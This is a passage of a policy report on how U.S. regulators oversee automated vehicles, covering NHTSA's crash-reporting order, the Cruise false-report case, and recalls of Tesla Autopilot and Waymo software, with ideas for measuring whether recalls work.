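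Companies have five calendar days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a "vulnerable road user". That term covers anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, including pedestrians and motorcyclists. The injured person or the airbag can be in any vehicle involved. For ADS vehicles, but not Level 2 cars, a crash also qualifies if any vehicle needs a tow.

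Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly, by the 15th of the month after they receive notice. They report every such crash in which they expect more than $1,000 of property damage. If they expect less damage, they report the crash only if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object. Companies do not file monthly reports for Level 2 cars. If a company learns something important after filing a five-day report, such as a change in the severity of an injury, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month.

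Three minor crashes illustrate the thresholds. In each, the system is on, nobody is hurt and no airbag deploys.

| Crash | Terms since June 2025 | Previous terms |
|---|---|---|
| Another car bumps a driverless taxi, causing $800 of damage | No report | Monthly report |
| The same taxi hits a post, causing $800 of damage | Monthly report | Monthly report |
| A Level 2 car hits a barrier and needs a tow | No report | Report within five days |

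If the taxi company learned about the post on 3 November, its report would be due by 15 December. The bump would also need a monthly report if the expected damage were $1,200, or a five-day report if a passenger in the other car went to hospital. If the car at the barrier were a driverless taxi, the tow alone would require a five-day report.

Companies must report details of the vehicle and the road, what the vehicle hit and whether police investigated, and must include a narrative of events before, during and after the crash. NHTSA publishes most of this every month, after removing personal details. Companies may claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. To withhold part of a narrative, a company must bracket those words and send NHTSA a letter justifying the claim.

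Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At the maximum daily rate, penalties for one missing report would take more than thirteen years to reach the cap.

### What reporting costs

In 2026 the order named 106 companies. NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, made up of 3,704 initial reports on Level 2 crashes, 5,425 on ADS crashes and 445 updates. It estimates that each report takes two hours, including twenty minutes of a lawyer's time.

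That comes to 19,208 hours of work a year, down from an estimated 31,319 under the previous terms. Some of the fall reflects better estimates and more experienced staff, so companies have not necessarily saved the whole difference. NHTSA estimates the labour cost at about $2.4 million, or roughly $23,000 per company named.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, questioned the cost estimates. But even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of developing an automated vehicle.

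### What the data leave out

The data contain crashes but no mileage. Suppose one company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 20 in 2 million. The second company crashes five times as often per mile, but the public files would show only that it had fewer crashes. A rise in reports may mean that the software has got worse or that more taxis are on the road, and nobody can tell from the reports alone whether automated vehicles are safer than human drivers.

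When NHTSA sought comments in 2026, several people asked it to collect more data. It replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that the order is an early warning system and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. This approach is reasonable for investigators, who need to spot suspicious crashes, but it leaves the public without a federal measure of how safe each company's vehicles are.

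Companies also differ in how many of their own crashes they detect. A driverless taxi has many sensors and usually belongs to a fleet that its operator monitors closely. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some of these cars send little or no crash data to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that a company with better data collection may report more crashes because it knows about more of them.

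Two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, show how large this gap can be. Consumer Reports (2026) cites findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates crashes but does not regulate companies. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the board's investigators contacted the company. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed that programme to transmit crash data.

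Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any company that can monitor its vehicles to look for crashes and report them. NHTSA answered that its definition of notice already covers information from any source. But that definition applies only to information that reaches the company, and Ford had none until the social media post. The order's current terms also give manufacturers a reason not to look, since better monitoring would mean more paperwork and a worse-looking record.

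Redactions mainly affect people outside NHTSA, because the agency receives the full text. The narrative is often the only part of a report that explains what the software did. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA says federal law bars it from giving confidential material to anyone else, including state governments. It also hopes federal reporting will replace a "patchwork" of state requirements, but a state that stopped requiring its own reports might lose details it needs to decide on a permit.

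The order does not cover dangerous driving unless it causes a crash. Waymo would not have had to report its car that tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane unless the car had caused one. Nor does a company have to report a driverless taxi that blocks a fire engine, even if people die because of the delay. The Department of Transportation has since urged developers to stop their vehicles obstructing emergency crews, calling a vehicle that cannot deal with them safely "a danger to the general public", as quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. NHTSA has to learn of such problems from complaints, the news or local officials, much as it did before 2021.

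The reports contain errors. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies recorded Level 2 systems as ADS and vice versa, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct the entries. The agency compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints. It has declined to require independent verification, which it says would delay the first warning and raise companies' costs.

### NHTSA's defence of the 2025 changes

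The June 2025 version relaxed the order in several ways. Previously, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and update those reports within ten. They also had to report every ADS crash, however minor, and file each month even if they had nothing to report. If several companies were connected with one crash, each might have had to report it. NHTSA now generally accepts one report per crash, which seems harmless because duplicates had sometimes confused its staff.

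NHTSA defends the longer deadline by arguing that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. It adds that most companies contact it directly after a particularly notable crash. The first argument is persuasive, although the slow follow-up also suggests that NHTSA lacked the staff to use faster reports.

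NHTSA says that after reading thousands of reports, it found "fender benders" less likely to lead to useful findings. It designed the new threshold to exclude many crashes in which another driver hits a stationary automated vehicle, but the exemption also covers moving vehicles. If an automated taxi brakes hard for no reason and the car behind taps it, causing $800 of damage, the company does not have to report the crash, even though a series of such crashes could be the first sign of a braking fault. NHTSA accepts that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash in which another vehicle hits it, but relies on more severe crashes and other sources to reveal the problem.

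NHTSA says less about why it dropped tow-aways as a reporting trigger for Level 2 cars. It kept the trigger for ADS vehicles because, it says, an ADS does all the driving and so warrants closer oversight. But the change removed information about Level 2 crashes, which were already the hardest to detect, and a tow is one of the few signs of a serious crash that does not depend on an injury or an airbag.

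NHTSA also rejected requests to relax the order further. One commenter wanted it to drop Level 2 systems entirely, but the agency refused, saying that reports on those systems had informed "numerous" investigations. It turned down the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's proposal to count the five days as business days, and it kept the 30-second window, partly because a change would make new reports harder to compare with old ones. The new damage and tow-away thresholds create the same difficulty, so a fall in reports after June 2025 would not by itself mean that vehicles had become safer. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would give the order's critics another chance to argue for changes.

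### Cruise and the crash of 2 October 2023

The order depends on companies describing their own crashes honestly, and Cruise did not do so in October 2023. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath it and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

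Cruise staff briefed NHTSA by video call the next morning. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the staff summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing.

Later that day Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the video and then filed the written report that the order at the time required within one day. The form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the company's narrative left out everything the taxi did after it first stopped, including the dragging. The ten-day update, filed on 11 October, had the same omission. NHTSA did, however, have video evidence of the dragging within a day of the crash.

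California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the first sanction. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service, effective immediately and with no set end date (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The department said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had "misrepresented" safety information, according to the Times of San Diego. KQED reported that Cruise's failure to disclose full details of the crash was among the reasons for the suspension. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide.

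Cruise first reported the dragging under the order on 3 November, ten days after the suspension. Four days later it began recalling its automated vehicles because their software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. The recall covered all 950 of Cruise's cars, according to Newsday.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise's summary, the evidence did not establish that anyone intended to mislead regulators in the 3 October briefings. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

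Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, about a year after the crash. NHTSA asserted that the company had known about the dragging when it filed both incomplete reports. Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can pursue the charge if the company breaks the terms. The charge concerned the written report, so the admission does not directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding about the oral briefings.

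The consent order does not explain how NHTSA set the penalty, but the crash reporting order has a maximum daily rate. Cruise left the first report uncorrected for 31 days and the second for 23. At today's maximum rate, those 54 days come to just over $1.5 million, so NHTSA may not have been able to demand much more for these two reports alone. The suspension of its permits cost Cruise far more because it shut the company out of its home market. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

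The consent order also required Cruise to supply much of the information that the general order omits. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report the number of vehicles and miles driven in each zip code, its important software updates, and known traffic violations, whether or not they led to a crash. NHTSA evidently considered this information useful and practical to collect, but required it only of a company that had already filed incomplete reports. The agency probably learned little from these reports because General Motors withdrew less than three months later.

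The case also weakens NHTSA's argument that companies call promptly after notable crashes. Cruise did call the next morning, but its staff left out the most important fact, the dragging. The written report gave prosecutors a document they could show was false. A five-day deadline might have served that purpose equally well, since Cruise still omitted the dragging on 11 October, after more than a week to investigate.

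### Whether reports lead to earlier action

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) states that finding defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur". Crash reports can help the agency meet that standard if it acts on minor crashes before a serious one happens.

The Cruise investigation is ambiguous on this point. When NHTSA began to examine how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it cited two injury reports filed under the order and two other incidents shown in videos on public websites. The reports helped prompt the investigation, but people had already been hurt, and the public videos showed as many incidents as the reports did.

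A larger sample would be more informative, and outsiders could assemble one. NHTSA listed the identification numbers of the two Cruise reports when it opened that case, and its public data use the same numbers. When NHTSA lists these numbers, researchers can measure, to within a month, how long it took to act after the first relevant report. If the order gives early warning, the first report should usually describe a minor crash, and NHTSA should open its investigation before anyone is severely injured by the same fault. If most investigations follow a death or a widely shared video, the reports are mainly helping NHTSA document problems it would have found anyway.

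The 2025 changes offer another test, because NHTSA stopped receiving reports of Level 2 crashes that involved only a tow but kept receiving them for ADS vehicles. If those reports had been giving useful warning, the agency should now open Level 2 investigations later, or after worse injuries, with no similar change for ADS. Only a large difference would be convincing, since investigations are few and changes in staffing or in the number of vehicles could hide a small effect.

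Researchers could also compare how quickly NHTSA responds to faults that cause reportable crashes and to faults that do not, such as blocking emergency vehicles. If it responds just as quickly to the second kind, which it learns of through complaints and the news, a lack of crash reports was probably not what slowed it down.

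## Whether investigations and recalls correct faulty driving software

When crash reports, complaints or news stories suggest that a vehicle is dangerous, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation decides what to do. The office follows the same procedure for everything from driverless taxis to child seats.

### From complaint to recall order

NHTSA screens consumer complaints before deciding whether to investigate. *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the agency's public guide to this work, counts 75,267 complaints in 2019, of which 32,482 needed a closer look. Staff rank each suspected fault by how often it occurs and how badly it could hurt someone, and they rank it higher if the driver would get no warning. A fault that could kill without warning can therefore justify an investigation after far fewer incidents than one that causes bruises.

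A formal investigation normally begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA sends the manufacturer detailed questions. If the answers do not resolve the matter, the agency moves to an engineering analysis. It may then test vehicles at its own research centre and question other manufacturers about similar products. NHTSA aims to complete a preliminary evaluation within four months and an engineering analysis within twelve.

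If investigators find enough evidence of a safety defect and the company has not acted, NHTSA can send a recall request letter, which the company can refuse. To order a recall, NHTSA must first announce an initial decision that a defect exists, give the company and the public a chance to respond, and then make a final decision. The company can challenge the order in federal court.

The last steps toward ordering a recall are slow. In May 2023 the airbag supplier ARC Automotive refused a request to recall tens of millions of inflators. NHTSA issued an initial decision that September and a revised one in July 2024, but had not issued a final order by the end of 2024.

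Companies nearly always recall before NHTSA orders them to. The agency oversaw 966 recalls in 2019 but opened only 37 investigations. A manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about a safety defect, so waiting for an order risks penalties for late notice. Recalling early also lets the company write the first public description of the fault and choose the remedy. For software, the remedy is often a remote update, which costs far less than replacing airbags and leaves less to dispute.

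NHTSA also benefits, because it gets a remedy without having to prove anything. When a company issues a recall after NHTSA urges it to, the agency calls this an "influenced recall", although companies usually call such recalls voluntary.

The manufacturer designs the recall remedy and does not need NHTSA's approval before installing a software fix. NHTSA's recall staff check that the paperwork is complete and track how many vehicles have been repaired. If problems continue, the agency can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Fixes therefore reach the road quickly, but NHTSA might not test them until after they are installed.

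### How the defect standard applies to software

The Safety Act does not specify how many failures make a product defective. Courts set the test, mostly in cases against General Motors in the 1970s, and NHTSA (2016) applied their rulings to automated driving in its enforcement bulletin.

A vehicle or part has a defect if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. A significant number is any that is more than trivial, which depends partly on how serious the failures are and how often similar products fail. NHTSA does not have to identify the cause. A failure can count even if the driver was at fault, because normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen.

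The defect must also create an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA judges whether it is likely to cause more than a negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths. For severe hazards such as engine fires, a very small number is enough, and the agency does not have to wait for the first injury.

Much of the law on vehicle defects suits driving software. Engineers cannot always explain why a system built on machine learning acted as it did, but NHTSA can rely on the system's record on the road. If the cause of a hazard is known, NHTSA considers the software defective even before it has failed in use. The rule on foreseeable misuse matters most for Level 2 systems, because their makers could otherwise blame crashes on drivers who stopped watching the road.

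Deciding what counts as a failure is harder for driving software than for a mechanical part such as a wheel, which has plainly failed if it breaks. Passing a stopped school bus breaks a traffic law, which gives NHTSA a fairly clear benchmark, but no law specifies exactly how cautiously a car should drive past a group of children on the pavement. The outcome of a case can also depend on whether NHTSA compares a driverless taxi with other driverless taxis or with human drivers, because a system might do badly in the first comparison and well in the second.

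### Tesla's Autopilot

In August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, after eleven crashes in which Teslas struck vehicles at emergency scenes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 8 June 2022.

NHTSA's closing summary of its Tesla Autopilot investigation, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 for reasons such as too little data or the other driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering, usually while the speed control stayed on. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

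In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA blamed Tesla's design as well as the drivers. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to determine when the hazard came into view, the driver had at least five seconds to see it. Where investigators could check the braking, 82% of drivers had braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had satisfied Tesla's own checks on whether they were paying attention.

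NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". When a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. The other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed, which made it easier for drivers to stay involved in driving.

News of the emergency scene crashes prompted NHTSA's investigation, but the crash reporting order supplied 510 of the 956 cases. The same analysis revealed a gap in the data. Tesla received automatic data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

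NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023. On 12 December Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. The recall came almost six years after the earliest crashes in NHTSA's analysis and 28 months after the investigation opened. The combined target for the investigation's two stages was 16 months.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the five parts of Tesla's remedy. Tesla enlarged the warnings on two models and monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on. It tightened the attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, though drivers could still use the system there. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. The fifth change was a setting that made it more obvious when the automatic steering had switched off, but drivers of cars already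 sold had to turn the setting on themselves and could turn it off again, even while driving.

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records that the agency closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day. NHTSA already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update, including all three types from the original investigation. Staff at the research centre obscured the cabin camera and could find no difference between old and updated cars in how the warnings began. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had released separate updates, to reduce skidding and crashes in high-speed turn lanes, without including them in the recall. A company that fixes a fault outside a recall avoids admitting a defect and leaves no recall record.

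The remedy may have reduced crashes, even though twenty occurred in cars that had received it. NHTSA's analysis of the year to August 2023 contains 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month. Twenty crashes in roughly four months would be a large fall, but the count was preliminary and excluded cars without the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow a proper comparison. The query was still open in late 2025, more than eighteen months after it began.

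By January 2026 Tesla had installed the remedy on 2,007,492 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a visit to a dealer rarely reach 99% of vehicles. But the completion rate measures only how many cars have the update, not how well the update works.

NHTSA has also opened investigations into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. Electrek reported that the agency had upgraded one to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles. It involves nine crashes, one of them fatal, and examines whether the system warns drivers when glare or fog blinds its cameras. Another, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove into the wrong lane.

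NHTSA has closed two other Tesla cases without a recall. One concerned Smart Summon, which lets an owner call the car across a car park. The agency said the incidents were few and minor. The other concerned sudden braking for no visible reason, and NHTSA cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". In both cases it added that closing the investigation did not rule out a defect.

### Waymo and school buses

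American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, some Waymo taxis began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was already designed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. The first known case was on 22 September, about a week after Waymo deployed the release widely.

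On the same date, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus near children getting off. NHTSA learned of it from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The reporting order did not require Waymo to report the incident because there was no crash. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other such incidents.

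Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and on 30 October the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule. It updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. However, the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at the start and end of the school day, but Waymo declined.

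Tanya Topka, the head of the defects office, then gently pressed Waymo in an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). She asked whether the company would suspend service as the district wanted, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned "to file a recall for the fix". Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later, and the company filed it on 10 December.

The cars already had the update, so the recall did not change them. But it required Waymo to explain the fault publicly, and it gave NHTSA a stated remedy to examine if the fault returned. It is unclear whether the investigation sped up the update. NHTSA opened it thirteen days before Waymo decided on the fix, but the company attributes that decision to its own analysis of a rise in such incidents.

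NHTSA also sent Waymo twelve sets of questions on 3 December. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded video of each incident, an explanation of why the software moved the car, and the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered. It also asked about the staff who advise the cars remotely, whose role became relevant within weeks.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had "active signals". The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the case and adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's update concerned how the car's software interpreted blocked buses, so it did not address the remote worker's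 error.

By late January, Austin had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board had opened its own investigation. That month, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA began a separate evaluation of whether the car had been cautious enough.

NHTSA opened a recall query into Waymo's school bus remedy on 6 November 2026. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Austin had first reported post-update incidents almost a year before the query opened.

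Accounts of the case give three vehicle counts. NHTSA estimated 2,000 when it opened the investigation. Waymo's recall report puts the number recalled at 3,067. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the recall query covers 2,895. That count may be lower because some of the recalled cars have since left the fleet.

Most incidents came after the fix, but the monthly rate may still have fallen, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix lasted almost a year. For example, if Waymo cars had passed 20 buses in the first two months and 40 in the next twelve, two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Growth in the fleet would also add incidents, and school holidays would reduce them. The record shows that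 the recall did not end the behaviour, but measuring any improvement requires the number of encounters, which NHTSA asked for.

### California's freeway ban and two more recalls

Waymo also had recurring trouble with construction zones. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after cars drove through such zones at speed. By autumn its cars were back on freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

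California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded within days by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide.

Days after the ban, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and for now Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways while it works on a permanent fix. The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already addressed with an update.

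Rivers reports that each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving automated systems, cites a press report that put the number at 3,871. Rivers wrote later and used the recall documents for other details, so the larger number is probably more reliable.

Waymo had used an interim remedy before, in May 2026, when it recalled cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Restricting where a car can go is often the safest immediate response to a fault that engineers do not yet know how to fix. A recall can record such a restriction, but NHTSA cannot impose one immediately because it issues no permits.

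### Comparing permits with recalls

| | Tesla Autopilot | Waymo and school buses | Waymo in closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First incident in the record | Early 2018 | 22 September 2025 | 1 October 2026 or soon after |
| First fix or restriction under the recall | December 2023 | 5 to 17 November 2025 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Recall filed | 12 December 2023 | 10 December 2025 | About 19 November 2026 |
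| Time from first incident to recall | Almost six years | 79 days | About seven weeks |
| Afterwards | 20 crashes in updated cars by April 2024 | Most known incidents came after the fix | Permanent fix still in development |

California's permit power worked faster than any federal investigation in the table. The state suspended Cruise 22 days after the dragging crash in 2023, and in 2026 it acted against Waymo within days of the November incidents. The main reason is that a company with a suspended permit has to persuade the regulator that its cars are safe, whereas NHTSA has to build a case that a defect exists while the cars stay on the road.

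A suspension does not repair the software, and it applies only within one state. Waymo left freeways elsewhere voluntarily. Suspending cars quickly also risks error, since officials who act on a handful of incidents may remove cars that are safer on average than the drivers who replace them. California limited that risk in 2026 by banning the cars from one kind of road and letting the rest of the service continue.

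Austin's experience suggests that violations can continue where companies don't need a permit. The school district had video of the violations but could do little except ask Waymo to stay away from schools, because Texas did not yet have a state authorisation that officials could withdraw. Waymo kept driving near schools, and the incidents continued.

The three cases do not fully support either the sufficiency view or Michael Brooks's criticisms. Tesla's is close to what Brooks described, with many injuries before the recall, an investigation that lasted years and a doubtful remedy. Waymo produced its school bus fix in 56 days, before any related collision, which is impressive for a car recall. But the behaviour came back, and Waymo's cars also entered construction zones again.

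Ownership probably explains much of the difference in how quickly Waymo and Tesla corrected problems. Waymo owns its cars, monitors them closely and can update or restrict the entire fleet. Tesla had to change how two million private owners used a feature they had paid for. It also had a commercial reason to keep that feature easy to use.

### NHTSA's staff and the Inspector General's audits

In 2020, NHTSA's defects office had more than 90 employees to cover every vehicle and part on the market. The previous year's complaints came to more than 800 per employee, and manufacturers also sent more than 125,000 technical reports and bulletins. The office still has to divide its attention between driving software and ordinary faults. On the day NHTSA opened the Waymo recall query, it also opened an investigation into burns from airbags in Ford Explorers.

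The office now seems to open few investigations. NHTSA numbers its cases in sequence each year. The Waymo school bus case, opened in mid-October 2025, was the thirteenth preliminary evaluation of that year, while a case about child seat clips, opened on 13 November 2026, was only the ninth of its year. Fewer cases do not necessarily mean less oversight. NHTSA argued in 2020 that regular talks with manufacturers had led to more recalls and made many formal investigations unnecessary, but outsiders cannot easily check this claim because the talks leave little public record.

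The Transportation Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, has repeatedly criticised the office. A 2015 audit found that NHTSA did not consistently work out what its early warning data would look like if no defect existed, so it could not separate real patterns from chance, National Law Review reported. After the enormous recall of Takata airbags, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA’s Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018) examined NHTSA's handling of recalls.

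NHTSA began to reorganise its defects office in 2016, partly to make investigations more timely. DOT Office of Inspector General (2023) found that the defects office still missed its own deadlines. The Inspector General's audits mostly concern mechanical faults. Delays matter more with software, because a company may replace the version under investigation several times before the investigators finish.

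### What Waymo's crash rates show

Waymo's defenders can point to its crash record. When Waymo announced the school bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). By September 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

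The pedestrian figure matches a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kusano and colleagues, most of whom worked for Waymo. They compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Human drivers fail to report many minor crashes, so the researchers adjusted for that. The size of the gap depends on the adjustment, but the adjustment alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. On the available evidence, Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do.

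Waymo's safety record does not show that federal oversight made its cars safe. Waymo could have achieved the same record because of its engineering, its fear of lawsuits, California's permits or the example of Cruise, whose business collapsed after one badly handled crash. NHTSA's powers apply in every state, so there are no American driverless taxis outside its reach to compare with Waymo's. NHTSA also oversaw Cruise and Tesla under the same law, with much worse results.

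Crash rates can also miss the faults that investigators most need to find. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not raise the crash rate, even if it nearly hit a child. Deaths are too rare to show how safe one version of the software is. Waymo's fleet drove about 18 million miles in the roughly nine weeks when the faulty school bus release was in wide use. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even a fleet no safer than human drivers would probably have had no deaths then.

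For the same reason, the recalls do not show that Waymo is dangerous overall. A company's cars can have a very low crash rate and still have a defect that ought to be fixed.

### NHTSA's plan for tests of driving competence

NHTSA plans to address the limits of acting after something goes wrong by writing tests that cars would have to pass. The Office of Management and Budget lists the project in the federal regulatory agenda as "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment". NHTSA would identify the competences that an automated vehicle needs, then develop objective, practicable and repeatable tests for them. It also wants measures that predict and track safety on the road.

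The project is at an early stage. The agenda scheduled an advance notice, a request for comments that precedes any draft rule, for October 2026. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July that officials aimed to finish before the president's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal. He wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies.

The government classes the project as deregulatory, partly because it expects a uniform federal approach to help companies that now face differing state laws. A federal standard could therefore weaken the permit systems that have acted fastest if it preempted state rules on the same aspects of driving.

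A test could have caught some of the faults described here. A track test with a stopped bus, flashing lights and a child crossing is easy to set up and repeat. But Waymo's fault appeared only when the software calculated that the car was blocking the bus, so a car might have passed several simple versions of the test. Companies would also have a reason to train their software for a fixed test. NHTSA could reduce this problem by varying the scenes, though too much variation would make it harder to meet the Safety Act's requirement that standards be stated in objective terms.

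A routine software update can also introduce a fault long after the cars enter service, as happened with the school bus fault. Under self-certification the company would run the tests itself, and its tests of the original software would not cover a later release unless NHTSA required companies to repeat them. A test of the car alone would also not cover the remote worker who gave the wrong answer in January, although the agenda mentions the vehicles' wider "concept of operations", which could include remote staff.

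### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence is the failure rate before and after each remedy. For school buses, this is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, calculated for each software release. NHTSA asked Waymo for most of the necessary data in December 2025. If the rate fell sharply in November 2025 and stayed low in later releases, the recall worked better than the raw count suggests. If the rate barely changed, the remedy failed, and if it fell but rose again with a new release, the remedy did not last.

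Tesla's recall allows a stronger comparison, because cars received the update at different times. Researchers could compare crashes per Autopilot mile in cars with and without the update during the same weeks, which would largely remove the effects of weather and season. They would have to allow for crashes that Tesla never learned about and for drivers who delayed the update because they disliked the extra warnings.

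Neither comparison would show whether companies would have fixed the faults without NHTSA. To find out, researchers need to compare similar faults that the agency did and did not investigate. Simply comparing all investigated faults with the rest would mislead, because NHTSA chooses the more serious ones to investigate. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) presents a dataset on how NHTSA's defect investigations begin, proceed and end, which could help establish how long cases take and what they lead to.

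NHTSA's screening grid could help researchers test whether investigations get faults corrected. Faults that scored just high enough for an investigation should resemble those that scored just too low. If NHTSA released the scores, researchers could see whether companies fixed the investigated faults sooner and whether fewer of them returned. Driving software alone has produced too few cases for such a study, so researchers would have to start with vehicle defects in general.

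## What existing agencies can and cannot do about AI

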